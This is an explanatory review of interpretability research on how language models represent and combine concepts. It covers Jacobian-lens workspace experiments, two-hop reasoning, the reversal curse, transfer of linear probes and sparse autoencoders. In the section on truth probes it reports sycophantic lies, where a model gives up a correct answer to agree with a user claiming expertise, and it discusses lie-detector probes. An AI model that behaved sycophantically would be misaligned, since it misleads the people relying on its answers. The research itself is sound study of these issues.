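The method, called the Jacobian lens, looks for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Suppose we change an activation in layer ℓ slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final layer's activations at this token and at later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes how each number in the final activation responds to each number in the earlier one. The researchers averaged this matrix over token positions and a thousand prompts:

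J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

They then multiplied J_ℓ by W, the matrix the model uses to turn final activations into a score for each token. Each row of the product WJ_ℓ is a direction in layer ℓ that corresponds to one token, such as "spider". Averaging mostly cancels out a direction that leads to the word "spider" in only one unusual prompt.

To replace one concept with another, the researchers measured how much of each concept's direction the activation contained and swapped the two amounts. For example, swapping turns an activation with 5 units of "spider", 1 unit of "ant" and a remainder into one with 1 unit of "spider", 5 units of "ant" and the same remainder.

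One test of this exchange used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally continues with "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers although the word isn't in the prompt. After "spider" was exchanged for "ant", the model answered "6", the number of legs on an ant.

On 50 such two-step prompts, with a randomly chosen replacement from the same category, the exchange produced the answer appropriate to the replacement in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is good evidence that the models often take two steps, because a model that had simply memorised "8" as the ending of that sentence would be unlikely to switch to "6".

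The models apparently computed the number from the animal. Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers directly, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth. If the "spider" direction already contained a little of "8", and the "ant" direction a little of "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

### Is the workspace a common medium?

A common medium should let many different processes use the same concept. The researchers tested this with prompts that mention France and ask for its capital, main language or continent. Replacing the model's direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed all three answers to the correct ones for China. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.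 Either the models handle small numbers elsewhere, or the directions for number words don't match the ones the models use to calculate.

Capitals and continents are both geography, so these questions stay mostly within one domain. In an experiment that covered several domains, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish or another language and replaced the language's name in the workspace with another. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model's example of a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, its word for "hello" from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and the old currency from the peseta to the franc. Across eight passages, the answers to such questions matched the replacement in nearly every trial. The model's answers about literature, vocabulary and money therefore all depended on the same concept.

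Different languages can also share the workspace. When the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", it answered with the Chinese word for "big", while the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Replacing these with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

The example closest to chess and grief combines a feeling with a choice in a game. The prompt listed earlier choices between A and B, ending with A, and included a statement that the outcome had made the model happy or sad. The model then had to choose again. It repeated A if the word was "happy" and switched to B if it was "sad". The lens showed words such as "repeat" in the first case and "switch" in the second, and swapping these plans reversed the model's choice in both cases. The answer depended on both the reported feeling and the previous choice, so the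 model had combined them. However, the prompt named both strategies, and repeating whatever made one happy is a very familiar pattern.

Most of a model's activity lies outside the workspace. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace, Sonnet 4.5 still continued the Spanish passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when a French sentence interrupted it. The model must therefore hold information about the language in another form, which these more routine tasks can use. A concept can have two copies that serve different processes, so replacing only one changes some of the model's behaviour and leaves the rest as it was.

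For 90 two-step prompts, the researchers also built a probe for the unspoken concept without using the lens, then split its direction into a part inside the workspace and a part outside. The inside part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for the outside part. When they swapped the outside part while holding the workspace fixed, its success rate fell to 6 per cent. Two concepts might therefore be easy to detect in a model but unavailable for two-step reasoning.

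The workspace also has limited space. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far appeared in the lens at any one token, and only one or two in any one layer. When a list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared almost at once. In the story about the chess player, a paragraph about the funeral might displace the Sicilian from the workspace. Attention can still retrieve information from earlier tokens, but a model could fail to connect two subjects simply because it read about them at different times. The same would be true of two unrelated facts about chess.

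The lens also can't show how concepts are bound together. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges this limit and notes that the basic lens finds only concepts that a single token can name. Most of its experiments used Claude models, but one of the invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues includes a replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

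### Facts that a model knows but can't chain

Older models often failed at two-step questions even when they could answer each step separately. This is called the compositionality gap, a term that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces to work from 2023. Failures on questions about the real world are hard to interpret, and so are successes, because the answer to the whole question may have appeared in the model's training data.

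Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" (a city). They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on all the single facts, with 30 wordings of every question and answer. The two facts of each chain were in separate documents. For 450 chains, the training data also included two-step questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" and their answers, so that the models could learn to chain facts. The researchers used the other 243 chains for testing.

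The models recalled the individual facts, and they did well on the test questions if they first wrote down who Russ's spouse was. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

One possible reason is the order of the layers. A model that finds "Hay" in layer 20 can't go back to layer 10 to look up where Hay was born. If this were the only problem, a random arrangement of facts would still work about half the time. Balesni and colleagues tried to fix the order by training only the earlier layers on marriages and only the later ones on birthplaces, but this didn't help. They also rewarded Llama for representing "Hay" in layer 10 when it read "Russ's spouse", but it learned to do this only for the training chains, not the test chains.

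In that experiment, the intermediate concept apparently never became active on the test questions, so there was nothing to combine. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports a different failure with real-world facts, in which models often retrieve the intermediate concept correctly but their later layers don't use it. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases.

Small changes to the experiment made the models succeed. Llama could chain two invented facts if they appeared in the same training document, or if the prompt contained both of them among ten unrelated chains. It could also sometimes chain an invented fact with one from its original training. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught it that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Over 17 sets of invented facts, Llama recalled more than 99 per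 cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones. If it could always chain two facts it knew, it should have answered about 64 per cent of the two-step questions correctly, but it answered only about 20 per cent.

These failures depended on how the models had learned the facts, not on whether the facts came from the same domain. The models couldn't combine a marriage with a birthplace, though both belong to biography, but they had more success combining a fictional person's preferences with the history of computing. A test for clusters would have to keep the method of learning constant and compare chains within one domain with chains across two.

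Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model may represent the same person in two ways. "Russ is married to Hay" teaches it to produce "Hay" as an output, while "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. The vector it learns for one purpose may not work for the other. Scala could be easier because the original training text mentions it many times in both roles, which would give the model more chances to connect them. Balesni and colleagues do not explain the difference.

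### How newer models do

Small models still do poorly on two-step questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of general text. The test prompt had three short sentences giving people's birth years, three saying that one person was born in the same year as another, and a final question. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right 33.3 per cent of the time, and no model reliably did better. The largest models began to show some ability, but it mostly disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text.

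This seems to conflict with Balesni and colleagues' finding that Llama 3 8B succeeded when both facts were in the prompt. The two models have about the same number of parameters, but Llama was trained on far more text, which may explain the difference. The models also weren't tested on the same questions, so one set may have been easier.

Larger commercial models do much better, at least with familiar facts. Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all of the 50 two-step prompts from the workspace experiments without writing anything down first. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49, and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. Balesni and colleagues cite evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, has some circuits that perform both steps and others that skip the intermediate step. Either kind could produce a correct answer, so the experiments that replace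 the intermediate concept are more informative than a high score.

Early failures at two-step questions are therefore poor evidence that language models in general can't combine separate facts. But the newer results mostly concern well-known facts about animals and countries. They don't show whether a large model could immediately chain two obscure facts from separate documents, as Balesni and colleagues' test required.

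### The reversal curse

A model that has learned "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" may be unable to answer "Who is Mary Stone's husband?". Researchers named this the reversal curse in 2023. Separate concept clusters can't explain the failure, because the statement and the question involve the same people and the same marriage, and the model can combine all these concepts in one direction. The failure therefore only resembles a breach of the generality constraint.

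*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) suggests that we shouldn't expect models to reverse sentences, because ordinary sentences are rarely reversible. For example, "night and day" suggests a contrast, while "day and night" suggests something that never stops. This may explain why a model doesn't reverse every sentence of the form "A is B", but not the failure with Tom and Mary, because if Mary is Tom's wife, Tom must be her husband.

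Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, showed that the usual design of language models doesn't prevent them from reversing facts. They gave each person and relation in an artificial world its own single vector, which the model used whether the person came first or last in a fact. The training data included both directions of each fact for some people and only one for others, and the model had to supply the missing directions. It scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a measure that gives 1 for ranking the correct person first, ½ for second, ⅓ for third, and so on.

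The difficulty arose when Wang and Sun gave people two-token names, as in ordinary text. One of the two reasons they propose resembles Balesni and colleagues' explanation. Wang and Sun suggest that a model represents Tom in its lower layers when it reads his name but in its upper layers when it is about to write it, and that it may never connect the two representations.

The other reason is that learning about one person can disturb what the model has learned about another. Suppose recognising Tom Smith activates a set of neurons with strengths α, and recognising Tom Stone activates an overlapping set with strengths β. Let gₐ and g_b be the changes that training would ideally make to the two men's representations. Wang and Sun show that one training step changes Tom Smith's representation by an amount proportional to

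‖α‖²·gₐ + (α·β)·g_b

If the patterns for Tom Smith and Tom Stone both have length 1 and their inner product is 0.5, half of the change intended for Tom Stone is also added to Tom Smith. Wang and Sun built a model that predicts the representation of a person instead of the person's name, and it learned to reverse facts. It did worse when more people shared a first or last name, as we would expect if their patterns overlapped.

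Other methods reduce the curse by changing the training. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised the success rate of a one-billion-parameter model from nearly zero to 50 per cent by changing its training data. But a model that passes the test may not have a single record of the marriage. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models that had learned to reverse facts by being trained to fill in hidden parts of sentences. This training worked only if the model had to predict the first person in the fact as well as the second. Probes and distances between activations suggested that the models stored the two directions as separate entries.

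Storing related facts in separate entries would be a problem for anyone who tries to correct a fact by editing a model's weights. If Tom divorces Mary and marries Jane, an editor could update the entry used to answer "Who is Tom's wife?" but the model might still answer "Tom" when asked for Mary's husband. The editor would have to find and change every entry that depends on the marriage, or check the edit with questions in both directions and in several wordings.

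### Writing out the steps

Balesni and colleagues' models could chain facts when they wrote out the intermediate step, even if they couldn't chain the same facts internally. Writing "Hay" turns the model's output into input, so the model can look up Hay's birthplace from the first layer onwards, using the representation of the name that it learned when it was trained on that fact.

The workspace experiments support this explanation. When the researchers suppressed the workspace in Sonnet 4.5 across a wide range of layers, its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. The written working apparently replaced some of what the model would otherwise have had to hold in its workspace.

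Writing out intermediate steps helps less when the model doesn't know what to write. The question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" includes the intermediate step, so the model only has to recall who Russ's spouse is. If the model stores Tom's marriage to Mary Stone only under his name, the question "Who is Mary Stone's husband?" doesn't lead it to Tom in the same way. The model could recall the wife of each man on a list, but this would be practical only with few candidates.

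The question about the chess player is also harder because "What will she play?" doesn't mention her brother. A model that starts by listing the usual replies to the king's pawn may never get to the funeral, however many steps it takes. Besides testing the model with and without written reasoning, an experimenter could also ask whether any of the openings would remind her of someone. If the model rules out the Sicilian only after this question, it can combine chess with grief but doesn't connect them without a prompt.

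## What probes can show about separate clusters

A model that predicts the chess player's move without using information about her brother may still represent her loss internally. Researchers can use probes to look for concepts like this that don't appear in the model's output. They can also train a probe in one domain and test it in another to look for evidence that the two domains share a concept.

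### Training and scoring a linear probe

To build a probe for "loss", a researcher labels some texts as being about a loss or not, runs the model on them and records one activation for each text, usually from a fixed layer at the last token. A linear probe multiplies the activation h by a list of weights w, adds a constant b and turns the result into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

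Suppose the activation has only two numbers, and the probe has weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = −1. A text with the activation (2, 1) gets a score of 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. A text with the activation (0.5, 1) gets a score of −1 and a probability of 0.27.

Training adjusts w and b to make the average penalty as small as possible. With a label y of +1 for texts about a loss and −1 for the rest, the usual penalty is

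log(1 + e^(−y(w·h + b)))

plus a small charge for large weights. If both texts in the example are about a loss, their penalties are 0.13 and 1.31, so training changes the weights mainly to raise the lower score. The final w is a direction in activation space.

Researchers then test the probe on new texts and usually report its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. If two texts about a loss score 2 and 0.5, and two texts about other things score 1 and −1, the text about a loss scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means the probe separates the texts perfectly but ranks them in reverse.

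### Decoding a concept and using it

A high probe score shows that an activation contains information about a concept, but the model may not use that information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right instruments might work out from the ripples what word the letters spelled, but the pond doesn't represent the word. Similarly, Armstrong and colleagues could decode a question's academic subject from activations even though they found no neurons dedicated to that subject.

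A probe can also score well by memorising. If it labels "walk" as a verb, it may have detected the word's grammatical role or only learned that "walk" goes with "verb". Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, then relabels the dataset to match. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy of a similar probe on the random ones. If the accuracies are 95 and 90 per cent, the selectivity is 5 points, and the high accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents grammar. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than more flexible ones with similar accuracy at labelling parts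 of speech.

Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out whether it uses what a probe detects. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, then added its direction to Qwen2-7B's activations while the model answered 617 new questions. The error rate was 56 per cent without intervention. It rose to 61 per cent when they pushed the activations towards "wrong" and fell to 52 per cent when they pushed them towards "right". Random directions changed it by less than one point. The model therefore seems to use the direction, although the effect is modest. When they erased the direction, detection fell to chance, but this shows only that the probes needed it.

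### A table of transfer scores

Suppose a researcher labels texts for "loss" in three domains, chess, mourning and money, then trains a probe in each domain and tests it in all three. To work out what the scores should be, let the activations vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and let "loss" move them by d units along the probe's direction. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For d = 2, the AUROC is 0.92. If the model has a single concept of loss, with the same direction in every domain, every probe works everywhere:

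| Trained on | Tested on chess | Tested on mourning | Tested on money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chess** | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| **Mourning** | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| **Money** | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

If the model has three copies of the concept at right angles to one another, each probe works only in its own domain:

| Trained on | Tested on chess | Tested on mourning | Tested on money |
|---|---|---|---|
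| **Chess** | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Mourning** | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| **Money** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

A model could also have a shared direction for loss plus an extra one for each domain. If the shared and extra parts are equally large and together still move the activation by 2 units, the off-diagonal scores are 0.76.

A single probe trained on all three domains can score well even when the model has no shared concept. In the model with three separate copies, this probe would learn the sum of their directions and score 0.79 in every domain, or 0.98 if "loss" moved the activation by 5 units instead of 2. A better test is to train the probe on two domains and test it on the third, where it would still score 0.50 if the copies were separate.

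### Probes for truth and error

Most research on transfer concerns probes that detect whether a statement is true or a model's answer is correct. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets. They trained linear probes on the activation at the token that contains the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On new questions from the same dataset, one model's probes scored 0.85 for trivia and 0.92 for mathematics.

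When Orgad and colleagues tested the probes on other datasets, most scores were above 0.5, but few beat a baseline that used only the model's output scores for the tokens in its answer. Transfer was better between tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. The researchers concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truth. Their scoring was generous because it counted a reversed ranking as successful transfer. But failing to beat the baseline doesn't rule out a shared internal signal, which might be no more informative than the output scores.

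Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found a similar pattern across seven datasets. Probes transferred between sets of general-knowledge questions, but not between those and biology or mathematics. Training on all the tasks except the one being tested didn't fix this, and neither did using the best weighted sum of the other tasks' directions. For most pairs of probes, the cosine similarity (the inner product of the two directions after scaling both to length 1) was below 0.5. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports no similarity above 0.31 between three tasks in five models.

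Low cosine similarity is weaker evidence of separate concepts than it appears, because cosine similarity counts even directions in which the activations hardly vary. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine similarity is −0.8, so they seem nearly opposite. But if the activations have a variance of 1 along the first axis and only 0.01 along the second, the probes give most texts similar scores. Weighting each axis by its variance raises the similarity to 0.83. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that a weighted measure of this kind explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer scores, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56 per cent.

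Ying and colleagues studied Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than the earlier ones, and found that probes transferred well between five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model gave up its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, and they take this as confirmation that general truth directions exist. Such a probe could also be adding up separate directions, as in the example with three copies of "loss", and they raise this possibility themselves. The good transfer between the five kinds of truth is better evidence for a shared component.

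There also seem to be domain-specific components. After removing the general directions, the researchers still found directions that detected truth in one domain but were close to chance in the others. They conclude that models have truth directions ranging from general to specific. Sycophancy may be less separate than the transfer scores suggest. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that transfer between lying and sycophancy reached 0.83 in a Gemma model when the probe used only a smaller subspace that the two share.

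A probe can fail to transfer even between statements about the same subject. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." It scored only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. Both sets require the same kind of geographical knowledge, and it would be odd for a model to have a separate concept of truth for lists of five cities.

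Cho and colleagues trained probes only on questions that invite common misconceptions, and these probes averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. When they trained probes on several datasets and tested them on another, the averages rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in five models. Probes would not transfer this well if each dataset had its own copy of the correctness signal, so the result is good evidence that some of the signal is shared. It seems to contradict Azizian and colleagues, but they tested answers that the models had produced themselves and included mathematics, while Cho and colleagues gave models prepared right and wrong answers.

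### Why a probe may fail to transfer

If a probe for "loss" works in chess but not in mourning, the model may have two concepts of loss. But the probe may instead have learned something that accompanies losing in the chess texts, such as a short game. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested for this problem with data in which truth and a suspected correlate conflict. In one test, the instructions asked for an answer in square brackets, but the right answer was in round brackets and the wrong one was in square brackets. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on true and false statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary scored 0.105, so it was mostly detecting whether the answer followed the instructions.

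The researchers then trained a similar probe with added examples in which the instructions demanded a false answer. It scored 1.000 on the test with brackets and 0.976 at telling true statements from false ones when the model was playing a character such as a flat-earther. The earlier probe had scored 0.885 on the role-play test. Better training data had improved a result that might have looked like evidence of a separate concept of truth for role-play.

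Researchers can also choose labels that a probe can't predict from many of the correlates of correctness. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained probes to detect whether the added word was appropriate. Each word followed right and wrong answers equally often, so the length or style of an answer couldn't reveal the label. Probes trained only on trivia scored between 0.57 and 0.74 on two other datasets and beat conventional probes in five of six comparisons. But the conventional probes used a different token, so the labels may not explain the whole improvement. All three datasets test factual recall, so the result is compatible with Orgad and colleagues' view that truth signals depend on the skill involved.

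Bhandari and colleagues found that small nonlinear probes beat the best linear ones in five of the six transfer tests. So a linear probe can fail because it is too simple to detect a shared signal.

A probe may also fail on new texts because they differ in length, format or difficulty, or because the concept becomes detectable at a different layer. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" scored close to 0 on statements containing "not" when it used layers 4 to 10, but worked well on them in the middle layers.

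Training a new probe on the new texts shows whether the concept is detectable there. On one dataset, Cho and colleagues' transferred probes scored 0.18 to 0.47, but a new probe scored 0.99. Scores well below 0.5 indicate a reversed signal rather than a missing one, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out. If the network held separate copies of the concept at right angles, a transferred probe would score about 0.5, so a reversal suggests that the probe relied on a correlate whose relation to the concept had changed.

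Finally, the two domains may share the concept but differ by a constant offset. Suppose chess texts score 2 if they are about a loss and −2 if they aren't, and the probe's threshold is 0. If mourning texts score 5 points lower, their scores are −3 and −7. The probe then classifies all of them as "no loss", although it still ranks them perfectly. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a real example. Truth probes trained on plain text still scored 0.92 and 0.99 on text in a chat format, because the direction was the same in both formats and only the offset differed.

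The following controls help to tell these explanations apart:

| Explanations | Control | How to interpret the result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate concepts or a correlate | Retrain the probe on texts from the original domain in which the correlate no longer goes with the concept | Transfer should improve only if the probe relied on the correlate |
| Separate concepts or a shift in the data | Match the two domains for length, format and difficulty, and compare several layers | Transfer should improve only if the shift caused the failure |
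| A correlate or a shift in the data | Test the original probe on texts from its own domain in which the correlate and the concept conflict | The probe should fail only if it relied on the correlate |
| An offset or any of the other three | Compare accuracy with AUROC in the new domain, or adjust the threshold there | High AUROC with low accuracy indicates an offset |

Researchers should calculate AUROC separately for each domain. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) describes a detector that scored 0.73 on three tasks combined but only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58 on the individual tasks. This can happen if errors are more common in some tasks than in others, because a detector can then score well on the combined tasks just by recognising which task an example comes from.

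These controls can't rule out a correlate that nobody has thought of. On Gemma 4 31B, one probe that von Klinski and colleagues tested was nearly perfect on all three of their tests for correlates but scored 0.171 on the role-play data. Interventions can provide more direct evidence. If moving activations along the direction learned from chess changes what the model writes about mourning, and moving them along random directions doesn't, the model probably uses the learned direction in both domains.

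### What successful transfer leaves open

A probe can also transfer by detecting something other than the intended concept. *Rift* (2026) describes lie detectors that scored 1.000 in all six transfers between three domains, but acknowledges that they may have detected a template common to the lies. One control is to train a classifier on the wording alone and see how well it transfers. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applies this to truth probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023. In one transfer, from statements about cities to negated statements about Spanish words, the wording-only classifier was right 50 per cent of the time and the probes 96 and 99 per cent, so wording can't explain the probes' success there.

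A probe that transfers between domains may still be detecting a different concept from the one it is named for. A model's judgement of its own answer usually matches whether the answer is correct, so a probe for correctness may detect the judgement instead. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two using correct answers that the model judged wrong and wrong answers that it judged correct. In all four models, directions associated with the model's judgement transferred between mathematics and questions about films. Directions associated with correctness scored below chance in every case.

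The probe for "loss" may detect the right concept in both chess and mourning even if the model can't combine other concepts from the two domains, because "loss" may only be a bridging concept, like "losing" in the earlier example. If a probe trained on one domain fails on the other, the model may still be able to combine concepts from both, since a later layer could read two separate copies of "loss" and use them together.

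Supervised probes also test only for concepts that someone has labelled, and one label may cover several concepts. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) describes two truth signals, one that depends on information passing from the question to the answer and one that depends only on the answer. A probe trained on the label "correct" could mix the two and might then fail to transfer to a dataset where only one is useful. A model may also have concepts with no ordinary name, perhaps for patterns in chess commentary that no player has described. If these formed a sealed cluster, a table of transfer scores for labelled concepts would not reveal it.

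## What dictionary learning assumes about a shared set of features

Dictionary learning doesn't need labels, so it can find concepts that probes would miss. It finds a large set of directions such that each of a model's activations is roughly a sum of a few of them. But it always returns a single list of directions, whether the model has one shared set of concepts or several separate clusters.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

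Researchers usually do dictionary learning on language models with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a longer list of numbers, f, with one number for each latent. The decoder uses this list to reconstruct the activation:

f = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, usually scaled to length 1. A latent is active if its entry in f is above zero, and the decoder then adds the latent's direction multiplied by that entry. The two b's are constant offsets that the SAE learns along with the matrices.

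To train an SAE, a researcher runs the language model on a large body of text, records the activations at one layer, and adjusts the SAE to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes the use of latents, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with directions that need not correspond to any concept, such as the axes of the individual neurons.

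Suppose an activation consists of 3 units of a chess direction and 1 unit of a sorrow direction, at right angles to each other, and λ is 0.1. If the dictionary contains both directions, the SAE can reconstruct the activation exactly, with a loss of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Leaving out sorrow lowers the penalty to 0.3 but adds a squared error of 1, for a total loss of 1.3. But if the activation contains only 0.03 units of sorrow, the loss is 0.303 with sorrow included and 0.3009 without it. The SAE can therefore achieve a lower loss by ignoring faint features, even if the model relies on them.

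Two common variants enforce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of f and sets the rest to zero, without using a sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold and sets any value below it to zero.

Training doesn't name the latents, so researchers look at the texts on which a latent is most active and describe what those texts have in common, or have a language model do this. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored such descriptions on 100 pieces of text that activated the latent and 100 that didn't. The average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

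The labels come from examples, so they depend on more than a latent's direction. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a direction alone doesn't determine which inputs activate a latent. With a low threshold, a latent for the chess direction might be active on every text about board games, and with a high one only on records of chess games. The inputs that activate a latent may also cover several human concepts, such as tigers and cars in one of their illustrations.

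A latent can get a convincing label even if the model hasn't learned the concept. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and some of the latents still received labels with high scores.

### One list for every input

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) says SAEs assume that the linear representation hypothesis holds and that only a few features are active at once. Together, these assumptions imply that one list of directions serves all inputs. The values in f change from text to text but the columns of W_dec don't, so a latent adds the same direction to a passage about chess as to one about a funeral.

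A model with sealed clusters can satisfy these assumptions, since its directions for chess and for emotions fit into one list. But a single list can mislead researchers if the meaning of a direction depends on the domain. For example, a network could use the same direction for "animate" in text about things and for "odd" in text about numbers, as long as another part of the activation indicates the domain.

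### Two systems with the same activations

Suppose that in each of two systems, every activation is a pair of numbers, each either 1 or −1, so every activation is at one of the four corners of a square.

| Activation | Input in system 1 | Input in system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | dog | red cube |
| (1, −1) | stone | red ball |
| (−1, 1) | seven | blue cube |
| (−1, −1) | eight | blue ball |

In system 1, the first number gives the domain, with 1 for things and −1 for numbers. The second number distinguishes animate from inanimate when the domain is things, and odd from even when the domain is numbers. In system 2, the first number gives the colour and the second gives the shape, and any colour can go with any shape.

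System 2 can combine "red" with either "cube" or "ball", but System 1 can't combine "animate" with "odd" because the first number would have to be 1 and −1 at once. Yet if all four inputs are equally common in both systems, their activations have exactly the same distribution. An SAE's loss depends only on the activations, so any given dictionary fits both systems equally well.

Two dictionaries of four latents can reconstruct these points perfectly with the decoder's offset at zero. The first has latents along the axes, with directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so reconstructing a corner takes two active latents, each with a value of 1, for a total activation of 2. The second has a latent pointing at each corner, so it can reconstruct a corner with only one active latent, with a value of √2, or about 1.41.

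With the corner latents, fewer latents are active and their values have a lower total. No dictionary with directions of length 1 could achieve a lower total, because the values must add up to at least the length of the activation, which is 1.41.

This result is sensible for system 1, where a researcher would label the latents "animals", "inanimate objects", "odd numbers" and "even numbers". For system 2, the labels would be "red cubes", "red balls", "blue cubes" and "blue balls", and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the system stores each combination whole. Latents along the axes would describe system 2 correctly, but one of them would be active on both "dog" and "seven" in system 1.

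A researcher can't tell the systems apart from the activations alone, but the inputs at each corner are one source of evidence. In system 2, the two corners where the second number is 1 contain red cubes and blue cubes, which share a shape. In system 1, those corners contain animals and odd numbers, which have nothing obvious in common.

Better evidence comes from how later layers use the activations. Suppose a researcher changes the second number from −1 to 1. In system 2, the model should stop predicting that the object will roll, whatever its colour. In system 1, the same change should affect whether the model writes "who" or "which" if the input is a thing, but whether it calls the input divisible by two if the input is a number.

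### Dictionaries of different sizes

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two at a time. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time.

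The number of latents grows quickly if the dictionary covers every combination. Representing 100 chess openings and 50 emotions separately takes 150 latents, but representing every pair takes 5,000. Training would probably produce latents only for the common pairs, since rare ones hardly affect the average loss. A large dictionary might have a latent for "losing and frustrated" but not for "Sicilian and bereaved", even if the model could combine the concepts in either pair.

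Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find what they call canonical units, a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. To test completeness, they added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones, using eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. If a latent improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already represented much of the same information, so the combined SAE added it twice.

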